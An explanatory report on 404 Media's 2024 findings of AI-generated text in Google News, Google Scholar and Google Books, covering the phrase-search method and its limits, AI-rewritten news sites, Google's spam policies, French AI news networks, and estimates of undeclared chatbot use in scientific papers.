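# 404 Media's reporting on AI-generated text in Google News, Google Scholar and Google Books

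## What 404 Media reported and how it found the text

Between January and April 2024, the technology news site 404 Media published three stories about AI-generated text in Google's search services. On January 18, Cox (2024) reported in *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles* that Google News was listing articles from sites that run other outlets' articles through an AI tool and publish the result as their own. In March, *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* reported that a search for "As of my last knowledge update", a stock phrase of ChatGPT, returned 115 results on Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic writing. In April, 404 Media searched Google Books for the same phrase and found dozens of books. Most of those in the first eight pages of results appeared to be AI-generated.

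The journalists Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox founded 404 Media in August 2023 and own it. They had worked together at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, and left after Vice's parent company filed for bankruptcy. Their founding statement promised a "reader-supported" business, and on its second anniversary the site said the business was working because of its subscribers. Cox wrote the Google News story and Maiberg the other two. The site had a stake in the subject because, as it reported in January 2024, spam sites were publishing AI rewrites of its articles, and Google Search sometimes placed the rewrites above the originals. Still, the stories name their examples and search terms, so readers could try the searches themselves.

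### What the three services search

A search service answers queries from its index, a stored collection of pages, papers or books. A separate process, ranking, decides the order of the results. An article can sit in an index for years without a reader ever seeing it because it ranks on the fortieth page of results. The complaint that Google lets poor material into its index is therefore different from the complaint that it puts poor material in front of people, and evidence for the first is not automatically evidence for the second.

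When Cox wrote the January story, a Google News search for CivitAI, an AI company that 404 Media had investigated at length, returned other sites' summaries of the investigations but not the investigations themselves. A reader can't tell from the results page whether Google's index lacked the investigations or its ranking system ranked them too low to appear.

Google News and Google Scholar both take in material largely by crawling, in which a program follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. Google told 404 Media that it considers websites for Google News automatically, and that its systems can take time to identify new ones. Cox pointed out that some sites may have got into Google News before chatbots were available to the public and switched to machine-written articles later.

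Google Scholar's crawler searches publishers' sites, university repositories and researchers' own pages, and collects documents that look like scholarly papers. No editor at Google first decides whether a journal is sound, whereas databases such as Scopus and Web of Science admit only selected journals. A paper from a journal that will print almost anything for a fee can therefore appear in Scholar beside one from a respected publisher.

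Google has scanned millions of library volumes for Google Books, and publishers and self-publishing authors also send it files of their books. Many of the machine-written titles that 404 Media found were also on sale at Amazon and at Google Play Books, Google's own e-book shop, which suggests that they arrived as files from their publishers. Google Books searches the full text of the books it holds, including many that it shows only in part, so a search can find one sentence in the middle of a 200-page guide. The Ngram Viewer, a Google tool that draws on the same collection, charts how often a word or phrase occurs in books each year.

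Google Discover is a separate product from Google News. It is a feed of recommended articles that people see on their phones without typing a query.

### A reader's tip and a six-word search

The Google News story began with a tip from Brian Penny, a ghostwriter who reads a lot of news. He noticed articles in Google News that looked like machine-made copies and sent screenshots to 404 Media. Cox then compared the headlines, wording and pictures of suspected copies with those of the articles they resembled. Some matches were hard to explain except as machine copying, such as an article that addressed "war of stars fans" where the original had Star Wars. Cox also wrote to the people behind the sites, and one of them confirmed using AI to copy other people's articles.

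Side-by-side comparison is good evidence that one article derives from another. It is weaker evidence that AI was used, since people rewrote each other's articles long before chatbots, so the emailed admission matters a good deal for the site it came from. The method is also slow, because someone has to recognize the original. Its advantage is that Penny and Cox found the copies through fairly ordinary searches, for topics such as "Star Wars theory", so the News story is evidence about how Google News ranks articles as well as which ones it indexes. Cox did limit some searches to the past 24 hours, though, which removes most competing articles and favors the newest ones.

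For Scholar and Books, Maiberg searched for "As of my last knowledge update", a stock chatbot phrase that people sometimes leave in published text by mistake. He needed no tip and no original to compare. The phrase is associated with early versions of ChatGPT, whose models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, learned from text collected up to a certain date and at first could not look up anything later. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, answers from such models often included a disclaimer about this, sometimes with the month and year. ZDNET's *Google Books and Scholar users beware* notes that questions about current events often triggered the disclaimer.

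The sentence is addressed to the person using the chatbot and doesn't belong in a finished text. It ends up there when that person copies the whole answer and nobody reads it closely afterwards. Wikipedia's editors give an example from November 2023, when someone added a passage to the article on the Chester Mental Health Center saying that, as of a last knowledge update in January 2022, the writer had no specific information about the center's current status. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* lists another giveaway, "regenerate response". That was the label on a button below ChatGPT's answers, so finding it in a paper suggests that an author selected everything on the screen and pasted it.

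Maiberg's Google Books story mentions that people had already used the trick to search Amazon product reviews, academic papers and online articles. The Amazon search seems to be one that Motherboard ran in April 2023, before 404 Media existed. Vice's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet* describes searching for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT used when it declined a request, and finding it in Amazon reviews. One review of a waist trimmer began by agreeing to write a positive review of the product.

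NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, applied the method to news sites at about the same time. According to Anchorage Daily News' *AI bots are everywhere now. These telltale words give them away* (2024), the analyst McKenzie Sadeghi and a colleague first noticed ChatGPT error messages in posts on X. They searched for the same wording elsewhere, including in Google's results, and found it on hundreds of websites that presented themselves as news outlets. Sadeghi said the messages get published because many such sites run with "little to no human oversight".

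### What a phrase search can prove

If a paper on lithium batteries in Google Scholar's index contains the words "As of my last knowledge update" and is not quoting anyone, a chatbot very likely wrote that sentence. The author, and any editor or reviewer who handled the paper, almost certainly missed it. 404 Media also found that the months and years given with the phrase in Scholar papers matched real ChatGPT knowledge updates. Someone inventing the sentence as a joke would have had to look up those dates.

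Many hits are not like that, however. A text about chatbots may well quote the phrase, and a search cannot tell quotation from accident. These are false positives, and all three outlets that ran the searches met them:

- In Google Books, 404 Media found titles about ChatGPT and machine learning that discussed the phrase and appeared to have human authors.
- In Google Scholar, Popular Science found that at least some of the hits it looked at were research on AI models.
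- Futurism repeated the Scholar search and got papers that listed ChatGPT as a "co-author" or examined its failings, alongside many others in which the authors had almost certainly pasted its output.

Someone therefore has to open the results and sort them, which is a reason to be careful with the figure of 115. 404 Media gave it as the number of results that the search returned. Popular Science repeated it as the number of articles that appeared to rely on pasted chatbot output, a stronger claim that Popular Science's own check of the hits undercuts.

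The sorting also depends on judgment. Maiberg wrote that the books "appear to be" machine-written, partly because of how they read, and people are often bad at judging this. Wikipedia's advice page cites a 2025 study in which readers did no better than chance at telling machine text from human text, and an experiment in which expert readers identified 90% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones. Those figures are for readers judging the writing itself, and a ChatGPT disclaimer in the middle of a guide to share trading is much stronger evidence than style.

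The larger problem is that the search misses AI-generated text if the author deleted the disclaimer, or if the model worded it differently or never produced one. One of the books in 404 Media's own story, a manual on marketing through Twitter, has a passage that begins "As of my last update in September 2021". A search for the exact six-word phrase would miss it because it lacks the word "knowledge". Vice made a similar point about its Amazon search, which could catch only low-effort spam that nobody had checked. In the same article, Filippo Menczer, who studies social media at Indiana University, called such slips "a very tiny tip of the iceberg". He was drawing on his experience with automated accounts and also had no count of the total.

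A little arithmetic shows why a number of hits cannot be turned into a number of machine-written texts. Let *M* be the number of machine-written texts in an index, *r* the fraction of them that still contain the phrase, and *F* the number of false positives. The number of hits is then

*H* = *rM* + *F*.

The search gives only *H*. Assuming *F* is zero, the 115 Scholar results would mean 1,150 machine-written papers if one in ten kept the phrase, and 115,000 if one in a thousand did. Nobody has measured *r*, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether the problem is trivial or very large. Calculating the machine-written share of the index would also require dividing *M* by the total number of papers in it, which Google does not publish.

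One leftover sentence also doesn't show how much of a work came from a machine. Some authors have a chatbot write the whole text, while others do the research themselves and use it to write an introduction or improve their English. Popular Science reports that around 30% of the scientists in a 2023 survey by the journal *Nature* said they had used AI tools to help write manuscripts, and defenders of the practice say it helps people who are not native English speakers. A stray disclaimer is a good reason to check the rest of the paper, including its data and references, but it is not a substitute for checking them.

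Hardly anyone searches Google Books for "As of my last knowledge update" unless they are looking for machine-written books, and Google made roughly this point in its reply to 404 Media. The search can show that Google Books has indexed such books, but to learn whether they reach people who want a guide to share trading, a reporter would have to search for guides to share trading.

The same searches are less useful now than they were in 2024. The October 2026 version of Wikipedia's advice page lists knowledge-cutoff disclaimers among its "historical indicators", dates them to roughly 2022 and 2023, and describes them as much less frequent in newer models. It also notes that current chatbots can search the web, which removes much of the reason for the disclaimer. Outright refusals, the source of "as an AI language model", have become rare as well. A search today would mostly find texts from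 the earlier period that are still in the index, along with a growing number of articles and studies that quote the phrase because of stories like 404 Media's. Because the models have changed, finding few recent hits would not show that people are publishing less machine-written text.

People still paste in chatbot remarks by mistake. Wikipedia's editors found a draft from April 2026 that included the instruction "Delete this section before submission", and another from May with a list of notes on how to submit it. Newer models also add hedges about their sources, such as that details are "not widely available". But the pasted instructions vary between texts, and people write such hedges too, so neither provides a fixed search phrase as distinctive as the one Maiberg typed into Google Scholar.

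## AI-rewritten articles in Google News

Cox's January 2024 story names four websites whose articles appeared in Google News and closely matched other outlets' work: Worldtimetodays.com, WatchdogWire, Examiner.com and PiPa News. The evidence that AI did the rewriting is much stronger for some sites than for others.

### The four sites

The article addressed to "war of stars fans" ran on Worldtimetodays.com. According to Cox, it came out a day after a very similar article on the website Distractify and used the same author photo. Worldtimetodays also ran a version of a Heavy.com article, with artwork that still bore Heavy.com's watermark. That version's listed author, Gary Graves, had published more than 40 articles in 24 hours. Heavy.com's editor-in-chief, Aaron Nobel, did not know the site, but told 404 Media that Heavy.com had come across many others over the years that copied and republished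 articles at scale.

WatchdogWire and Examiner.com turned up in a search for news about Midjourney, an AI image generator. Every day, the two sites published articles in quick succession with the same pictures and identical or very similar headlines. Almost all of these resembled articles on Watcher.Guru, a news site with 2.1 million Twitter followers. Ahmed Baig, a listed author at WatchdogWire, had published more than 500 articles in 30 days. He also described himself as the site's editor-in-chief and as head of SEO (search engine optimization, or getting pages to rank higher) at a company called Sproutica. A contact address for Examiner.com used Sproutica's domain.

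When 404 Media wrote to that address, someone who signed off as "Nabeel" confirmed that Examiner.com was using AI to copy other people's articles. Nabeel said a writer proofread the AI versions because they sometimes contained text that was out of context, and called the project an unsuccessful experiment, with more than 400 stories attracting fewer than 1,000 visits. Watcher.Guru said it had no connection with either site and accused both of using AI to steal its articles and images.

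The fourth case came from a screenshot of Google News results taken by Penny, the reader who tipped off 404 Media. It showed an article by the Canadian broadcaster CBC and one from PiPa News with a very similar headline and text. PiPa News did not reply to questions. CBC said it knew of a growing number of outlets using its articles without a license and was sending takedown requests.

Only Examiner.com admitted to using AI. The evidence against WatchdogWire is its links to Examiner.com and Watcher.Guru's accusation. The evidence against Worldtimetodays is how fast it publishes and a substitution that a human Star Wars fan would not make. The only evidence against PiPa News is the resemblance.

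### Google's reply

Google told 404 Media that it ranks content by quality, not by how it was produced, but treats automatically generated content as spam if its main purpose is to gain ranking. Under this policy, other AI-written articles can appear in Google News on the same terms as human-written ones.

There is a sensible case for the policy, because automated text can be accurate and useful, and excluding all of it would require a detector that never mistook human writing for machine writing. But the policy works badly for rewrites. A competent paraphrase of a good article contains most of the same facts, so a system that evaluates each page separately can rate it as good journalism. Google also said its News ranking systems aim to reward original content. By that standard, a copy should rank below its source whether a machine or a person wrote it.

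According to Gizmodo's *Google Sheds Responsibility for AI Sites Dominating Search Results*, Google called the claims in the story "inaccurate" and also said that the sites "only appeared for artificially narrow queries", including some that filtered out the date of the original article.

This objection is fair for the Star Wars example. Distractify published the original on a Tuesday, Worldtimetodays published its version the next day, and the search covered only the past 24 hours, so the original may well have been too old to appear. Cox found the Heavy.com copy with a similar setting. Gizmodo wrote that it could not confirm what Google said about filters, but Cox's story states the time limit in both cases.

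The objection is less convincing for the other examples. Cox mentions no date filter for the Midjourney search, and the name of a well-known AI tool is not a narrow query. In the PiPa News screenshot, the CBC original and the apparent rewrite appear together, so no filter had removed the original.

After 404 Media asked Google for comment, Penny found that WatchdogWire and Examiner.com had disappeared from the results for "midjourney" and for "stable diffusion", another image generator. Google may have removed them, presumably for breaking its rules, but it did not answer when 404 Media asked several times whether it had acted. Search results also change without anyone intervening. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) reports that, on average, 35.7% of the pages returned for a query in October 2023 still came up for the same query in March 2024. That figure compares ordinary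 Google Search results five months apart, so it is only a rough guide to how much Google News results change over a few days.

The best evidence in Google's favor is Nabeel's figure of fewer than 1,000 visits from Google Search for more than 400 stories, an average of under 2.5 visits per story. The figure is self-reported, covers one site and is for Search rather than News, but someone trying to make money from copied articles had little reason to understate their success to a reporter who had just caught them. The examples also don't fully support the word "boosting" in the headline. They show that Google News listed copies and sometimes placed them where a reader would see them, but not that it favored them over other sites.

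Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, told one of the 404 Media journalists in a reply on X that he understood the frustration of a new publication that wanted to appear quickly in Google News. He encouraged 404 Media to let Google's crawler past its paywall. Gizmodo objected that the paywall covered only a small part of 404 Media's work, and that Distractify had no paywall and was more than ten years old.

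Sullivan was answering a real complaint, since the CivitAI investigations were not the only 404 Media articles missing from topic searches. Such searches are one of the main ways a small outlet finds new readers, so the site stood to gain from a change in how Google News worked. But its age and paywall could at most explain why its own articles were missing, not why Google News listed copies of articles from Heavy.com and CBC.

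### Email sign-up and a $365.63 rewriting site

In December 2023, 404 Media's journalists noticed AI rewrites of their own articles. Digital Information World, another site that Google News indexed, soon published what 404 Media described as an illegible AI version of its story about Google News. The byline was that of a dental surgeon who posted an article roughly every six minutes.

Within weeks, 404 Media began requiring an email address from anyone who wanted to read most of its articles. In *We Need Your Email Address*, the site explained that it wanted to keep out the programs that copied its articles and to reach readers by newsletter without depending on Google or social media. It said that the copying had stopped "for the moment" and that more people were becoming paying subscribers.

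Koebler also tried the tools that rewriting sites use. SpinRewriter could make 1,000 slightly different versions of an article with one click and publish them automatically. Users gave Byword the addresses of competitors' articles, and it generated new ones from them. Byword's makers advertised an "SEO heist" in which a customer had copied the outline of a competitor's site, generated 1,800 articles and taken 3.6 million visits. They also told customers that Google would not penalize them for generating articles in bulk. That conclusion is understandable given what Google had just told 404 Media about quality and production, but Google's statement also described mass production for ranking purposes as spam.

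In June 2024 a 404 Media reporter paid a freelancer in Turkey, hired through the marketplace Fiverr, to build a site that used ChatGPT to rewrite other outlets' technology news and publish the results without human involvement. The freelancer built the site, Prototype.Press, in two days, and the project cost $365.63 in total. On June 17 the site published 53 articles, including an uncredited version of a story the reporter had published on 404 Media the same day. The articles were short, in perfect English and, as far as the reporter could tell, accurate.

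In the experiment, a few hundred dollars bought more articles in a day than four journalists could report in weeks, so a site like this can make a profit even if almost nobody reads any single article. The experiment also suggests that "war of stars fans" was an unusually careless case. Prototype.Press had no odd phrases for a reader to notice, so a reader would have needed to know the original article to recognize the rewrite.

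### Google's rules on mass-produced text

In March 2024 Google introduced a policy on scaled content abuse, the mass production of pages mainly to gain search ranking. Its earlier rule concerned automatically generated text, but the new one applies whether people, machines or both produce the pages. A publisher can therefore no longer avoid Google's rules by having a writer tidy up machine-generated text, as Nabeel said Examiner.com did. At the same time, Google announced a rule against expired domain abuse, which is buying an abandoned web address to exploit the reputation its former owner built up with search engines. Examiner.com had once belonged to a legitimate news service, but the domain had passed through several owners and it is not clear that the rule would have applied.

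Neither policy bans AI text. Google's guidance for website owners still recommends AI tools for researching a topic and adding structure to original work. On October 1, 2026, Google added a passage explaining that language models predict likely sequences of words and can therefore get facts wrong. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing* that the page now calls it "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before it goes online. Google did not change its warning about scaled content abuse and announced no change to its ranking.

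Manual checking would rule out a fully automatic site such as Prototype.Press. Some publishers openly do without it. In November 2026, Acrimed's *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA* quoted a French local news site's legal notice, which states that a computer program writes the articles and that they go online without a human reading them first. But fact-checking does little for the outlets whose work a site copies. An accurate rewrite of a CBC story passes a fact-check because CBC's reporters got the facts right.

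### French news sites and Google Discover

The most detailed later evidence comes from France and mostly concerns Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles, rather than Google News. Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the news site Next, began collecting AI-generated news sites in early 2024 after Google Alerts kept sending him to outlets he had never heard of. He found about 70 at first. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) reports that his list had passed 4,000 by July 2025. By July 2026 it had reached 15,000 in French alone.

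Manach checks whether a site's listed authors exist, how many articles they publish and at what hours, who owns the site, and which other sites share its owner or advertising account. Cox did something similar with Baig and Sproutica, on a much smaller scale. Manach doesn't use automatic AI detectors, which he considers too unreliable. His method works well for finding networks, but outsiders can't easily check the results, because they depend on his judgment of each site and he keeps the full list secret so that owners don't move to new addresses.

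The number of sites is also a poor guide to how many people read them. Manach told Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, that fewer than 300 publishers had launched more than three-quarters of them, and that some ran very large networks mainly to place links. Search engines treat links as a sign of importance, so owners of such networks can sell links to sites that want to rank higher. Many of the pages can serve this purpose without any human readers.

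Other owners do want readers, and they mainly target Discover because a successful article there can earn thousands of dollars a day in advertising. In *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings* (Waugh, 2025), Manach said they buy expired domains that Google News or Discover used to list, generate several articles about whatever is trending, and sometimes pay for fake clicks so that Google's system registers interest. The same article reports that a false story about free television licenses for people over 60 topped the British Discover rankings in November 2025, with an estimated potential audience of 2.95 million. An AI detector classed the story as fully machine-written. Google said it was working on a "fix".

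Manach told Jordaan that, in the summer of 2025, AI-generated sites made up 33% of the 120 technology news sites that Google News recommended most, and almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most. If his classification is right, this is much stronger evidence than Cox's handful of examples, because it starts from what Google recommended and not from sites that someone already suspected. But it counts sites rather than articles or readers, so a site that Google recommends constantly counts the same as one that barely makes the list.

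The measurement company Médiamétrie checked the browsing of a panel of 20,000 people for visits to sites on Manach's list that had appeared among Discover's top 1,000. Krug and Manach (2025), in *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA*, report that the sites reached 15.7 million people in October 2025, or about a quarter of the French population. But visitors spent only 25 seconds on a page, compared with 68 seconds on news sites in general, and opened about 4.4 million pages a day, compared with 171 million for news sites.

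The monthly audience had risen to 23 million by April 2026, according to *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) by GESTE, an association of French online publishers. Part of the increase may come from adding sites recommended by Microsoft's MSN portal to the list. More than 60% of the traffic came from Google, down from 77% in the earlier study. Both studies show that Google is the main route to these sites, but neither separates traffic from Discover, News and Search.

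On the night of November 3, 2026, Google removed nine of the largest AI-generated news sites from Discover, according to Le Fil IA's *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by Next. No human read the summary before it was published. The nine sites included three owned by the media group Reworld Media and four that a contractor ran under the names of the newspapers Ouest-France and 20 Minutes. Together they had supplied about 2% of the articles that Discover showed in France. In an email to one publisher, Google reportedly cited scaled content abuse and cloaking, which means showing search engine crawlers different content from what readers see. If the summary is accurate, Google punished the sites for breaking its spam rules and not simply for using AI, which is consistent with what it told 404 Media in 2024.

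A month later, at an event in Zurich on December 4, Google presented a broader change. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals*, reproduces a slide saying that Discover now uses signals from Search that "precisely target AI slop", a common term for low-quality AI-generated content. Google said that user complaints and negative reactions had since fallen substantially, but the slide gave no numbers. Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, also describes an eligibility check that filters out low-quality content and policy violations. A year earlier, Google had described Discover as only minimally aligned with Search ranking. The announcement was about Discover and does not establish that Google News uses the same signals.

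### How much AI text is published and how much ranks

Complaints that Google Search was getting worse were common before ChatGPT. Bevendorff and colleagues tested them in *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), which came out in the same month as Cox's story. For a year, they tracked the results of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 7,392 product-review queries, and compared them with what a simple search system retrieved from a large stored copy of the web. Only a small portion of the product reviews on the web used affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader buys something, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler text. Google's updates reduced the spam only temporarily.

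The study covers one kind of query and one year, and it did not measure AI text. But the researchers expected AI to make things worse, and told 404 Media that ChatGPT could easily produce text they would normally classify as content-farm material. The later *Data Voids* study found that three core updates and two spam updates by Google had no large effect on the average quality of websites in Google's results, but it cautions that an average can hide changes for particular kinds of query.

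Researchers have since measured how much of the web's text is AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used several detectors on a sample of more than 5 million web pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. Before 2022, hardly any of the pages contained AI-generated text, but by August 2026 almost a quarter did. Graphite, an SEO firm, looked only at articles and found in 2025 that about half of new ones were AI-generated. However, it classed only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search as AI-generated.

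These figures differ partly because they count different things. A page "contains" AI text if even one paragraph is AI-generated, whereas Graphite looked at whether AI had written most of the article. Graphite's 50% is also a share of newly published articles, while search results include pages from many years, most of them written before chatbots existed.

The rest comes from ranking. *The uneven rise* found that AI text is most common on the pages least central to the web's network of links, and least common on the most central ones. Search engines favor pages that many others link to, so they favor human-written pages even without detecting AI text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of every 1,000 pages are peripheral and 27% of those contain AI text, while the other 100 are central and 7% of them do. Then 25% of all pages contain AI text, but if a search engine takes half its results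 from each group, only 17% of its results do.

The low share of AI text in search results therefore doesn't prove that Google filters it out. Position Zéro's *Google pénalise-t-il le contenu IA ?* (2026) describes a study in which Ahrefs, a company that sells SEO tools, examined 331,000 pages and found no sign that Google automatically excludes AI text.

Links take time to accumulate, which may be why rewriting sites do better in News and Discover than in Search. Schwartz suggests that Discover's articles are often too new for Google to use all the signals it has for older pages. The same would apply to a Google News article only a few hours old, particularly if its publisher has bought a domain that Google already trusts.

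## Chatbot text in papers on Google Scholar

An editor and outside reviewers normally check a paper before a research journal publishes it, so the chatbot sentences that Maiberg found through Google Scholar in March 2024 reflected badly on journals as well as authors.

### Small journals and one well-known one

Most of the papers Maiberg looked at came from small journals with low editorial standards. Boing Boing (2024) quotes his example, the Open Access Research Journal of Engineering and Technology, which advertised low charges, an "e-certificate" of publication, acceptance within 48 hours and publication within four days. Few reviewers could assess a paper properly in two days. Maiberg called such journals "paper mills", though other writers use that term for businesses that sell researchers authorship of ready-made papers.

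Surfaces and Interfaces, a peer-reviewed journal from Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, published a paper on lithium metal batteries whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Maiberg credited the find to Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, who had posted it on X the week before 404 Media's story. Al-Sibai, in *Scientists Caught Generating “Academic Papers” Using ChatGPT*, also points to a post by the blog Life After My Ph.D. that showed numerous papers with chatbot phrases. Maiberg added a count of the results and a reply from the journal's editor, Michael Naughton, who said the journal was "addressing" the paper.

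Elsevier let authors use chatbots for drafting if they declared it, so the problems were that the declaration was missing and that nobody had noticed the text. Harris (2024), in *ChatGPT writes the first sentence of an ElsevierConnect article*, quotes an X post in which Guillaume Cabanac, who studies computer-generated papers, asked how the coauthors, editor, reviewers and typesetters could all have missed it. David Crotty, who runs Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press, suggested in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that authors may add such text after the main review. Reviewers of a revised paper often check only the changes they asked for, and many journals leave typesetting to contractors and don't reread the final version closely.

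The search that had given Maiberg 115 results returned 186 by March 23, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI nonsense found in over 100 research papers* (2024). Journals are unlikely to have published 71 more such papers in under a week, so the rise probably came more from how Scholar updates its index and counts results.

### Which hits were real

Haider, Söderström and colleagues published *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* in a Harvard journal on misinformation in September 2024. They used a program to collect 227 papers containing "as of my last knowledge update" or "I don't have access to real-time data". After reading the papers together, they excluded 88 that declared chatbot use or had another legitimate reason for the phrase. They judged the other 139, or 61%, to be cases of undeclared or deceptive use. If the same share held for Maiberg's 115 results, about 70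 would be such cases.

Of the 139 papers, 89 were in journals that the main curated databases did not list, 19 were in journals that at least one of them listed, 19 were student papers from university collections, and 12 were working papers. This supports Maiberg's impression that obscure journals were the main source, but about one paper in seven was in a listed journal, which a careful reader might have trusted for that reason.

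The word "fabricated" in the title is stronger than the evidence. The researchers thought that almost all of the 139 papers probably contained AI-generated text throughout, but they judged this by reading and did not check whether the authors had invented data. They decided together which papers were deceptive, so they could not measure how often two people working separately would have agreed. The agreement score they report is for sorting the papers by subject.

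Their evidence that the papers spread is stronger. They searched Google for the exact titles and found the 20 health papers at 46 web addresses and the 27 environment papers at 56. The most common location was ResearchGate, a networking site for academics. If a journal retracts a paper, these copies stay online, and Scholar can keep listing them without a warning.

Haider and colleagues fear that this makes "evidence hacking" easier, their term for the coordinated, malicious manipulation of evidence that a society relies on. An opponent of vaccination, for example, could generate scientific-looking papers full of the terms people search for, put them where Scholar's crawler will find them, and cite them in public arguments. Even without AI, climate deniers already often cite badly done studies that look scientific, and a retraction can win such a movement more followers if people take it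 as proof of suppression.

The study shows that a manipulation campaign would be possible, but it doesn't link any of the 139 papers to one. The researchers note that 57% of the papers concerned health, the environment or computing, which they consider open to manipulation. But they don't say how common these subjects are in Scholar as a whole, and the largest of the three groups was computing, where one would expect early use of ChatGPT anyway. Most of these papers look more like the work of people who needed a publication than of propagandists, who would have had good reason to delete the disclaimer.

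As a partial remedy, the researchers propose that Scholar let users filter results by peer review, document type and whether a curated database lists the journal, none of which it offered in 2024. A filter for listed journals would have hidden 120 of the 139 papers. It would also hide good theses, reports and papers from journals that the databases overlook, so it would work better as an option than as the default. The researchers also want Google to publish clear criteria for what Scholar includes, and they argue for a free academic search engine run in the public interest.

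### Four articles in 5.7 million

Crotty had already argued in March that the alarm was overblown. He wrote that Scholar is deliberately open, which lets it include work that more selective databases miss, often because the work is not in English or comes from poorer countries. But this openness also brings in rough drafts, unpublishable manuscripts and papers on obscure websites, so nobody should be surprised when some of them are bad.

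To see how often chatbot text got into journals, he searched Dimensions, a research database that is broader than Web of Science but narrower than Scholar. He counted only research articles published after November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release:

| Phrase | Articles found | About ChatGPT or AI | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly, here is" | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| "as of my last knowledge update" | 6 | 4 | 2 |
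| "I don't have access to real-time data" | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Dimensions listed nearly 5.7 million articles for the period, so four suspect ones come to 0.00007%, or about one in 1.4 million.

Crotty then tried a longer list of 77 suspected cases kept by Retraction Watch, a group that tracks withdrawn papers. He removed 32 book chapters, preprints (papers posted before peer review) and conference papers, and gave the resulting failure rate as 0.00056%. The rate should be about 0.0008%, which is the remaining 45 cases divided by 5.7 million. He seems to have divided the 32 he removed instead. The error makes little difference to his argument, since the corrected rate is still less than one article in 100,000.

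His objection works well against the idea that reputable journals were full of pasted disclaimers. A few months later, several researchers who investigate problem papers similarly told Lawler (2024), in *Flood of 'junk'*, that such blatant cases were rare and unlikely to get through review at the most prestigious journals.

But the figure counts only papers in which a chatbot's remarks were carelessly left in. Crotty acknowledged that Dimensions takes time to add new articles, and it did not yet include the two Elsevier papers that had started the argument. The figure also describes Dimensions, not the results that Scholar users see. Haider and colleagues point out that library guides and fact-checkers recommend Scholar as a credible source, and Crotty complained that people wrongly take a listing there as a sign of quality. So even if the rate is low for journal articles, there could still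 be a real problem for students, journalists and patients who search Scholar and can't easily tell a journal article from an uploaded draft.

How often readers run into such papers is still unclear. Haider and colleagues note that Scholar's ranking favors older and highly cited work, which should push most of these papers well down the results for an ordinary query.

### Estimating how many papers use AI

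Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, runs Academ-AI, an online collection of papers that appear to contain undeclared chatbot text. Its first 768 examples included work in journals, conference proceedings and textbooks from highly respected publishers, and very few had been corrected. Such text seemed to appear more often in journals with higher citation rates and higher fees, which suggests that the problem is not confined to obscure journals. But prominent journals have more readers, so someone is more likely to notice and report a stray phrase there. The collection also cannot show what share of all papers has the problem.

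Word counts can give a rough answer. Chatbots use certain words, such as "intricate" and "meticulous", more than researchers did before 2022. Suppose a word appears in 1% of papers written without AI and 11% of those written with it, and that it now appears in 3% of all papers. If *a* is the share written with AI, then

3 = 1 × (1 − *a*) + 11 × *a*,

which gives *a* = 0.2, or 20%. These numbers are invented, and real studies use many words at once, but the principle is the same. The method estimates a share for a large group of papers without showing which ones used AI. It can go wrong if researchers start using the words themselves, either because language changes or because they have read so much chatbot prose.

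Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, used such words to estimate that at least 60,000 papers published in 2023, slightly more than 1% of the total, may have involved a chatbot. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reports this along with another study's estimate of up to 17.5% for recent computer science papers. The magazine also searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and found that "delve" appeared 349 times in 2020, 2,847 times in 2023, and 2,630 times in the first part of 2024.

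Gray and Crotty both searched Dimensions, so their results allow a rough comparison. Gray's 60,000 papers outnumber Crotty's four suspect articles by 15,000 to one. The periods and types of paper don't match exactly, and someone who uses ChatGPT only to tidy up English would rarely get a disclaimer to leave in the paper. Still, a phrase search clearly misses nearly all AI-assisted papers.

Physics World describes an analysis by Yi Bu of Peking University and colleagues, who found a dramatic increase in AI-assisted writing across all scientific disciplines since 2023. About 70% of journals had adopted policies on it, most requiring authors to disclose it. But authors declared using AI writing tools in only 76 of more than 75,000 sampled papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026), which also reports that one in 40 suspected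 users admitted it. Glynn told The Scientist that there is no objectively correct way to do this kind of analysis, but considered the team's approach better than some.

These figures measure AI use in writing papers, not the number of fake papers. The AI-assisted share includes real research whose author used a chatbot to correct the English, as well as fraudulent papers generated entirely by a chatbot. It would not include a faked study that someone wrote without AI.

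Lawler describes a case of theft. In March 2024, a journal asked Samuel Payne, a bioinformatics professor at Brigham Young University, to review a paper that turned out to be his own study, apparently reworded by an AI program. Payne rejected it, but it later appeared in the Wiley journal Proteomics. Like the rewritten articles in Google News, the copy was discovered because someone who knew the original happened to read it.

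### References to papers that don't exist

Chatbots also invent references, which are easier to check than writing style because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. A commenter on Crotty's post mentioned a recent submission with only five references, two of them fake.

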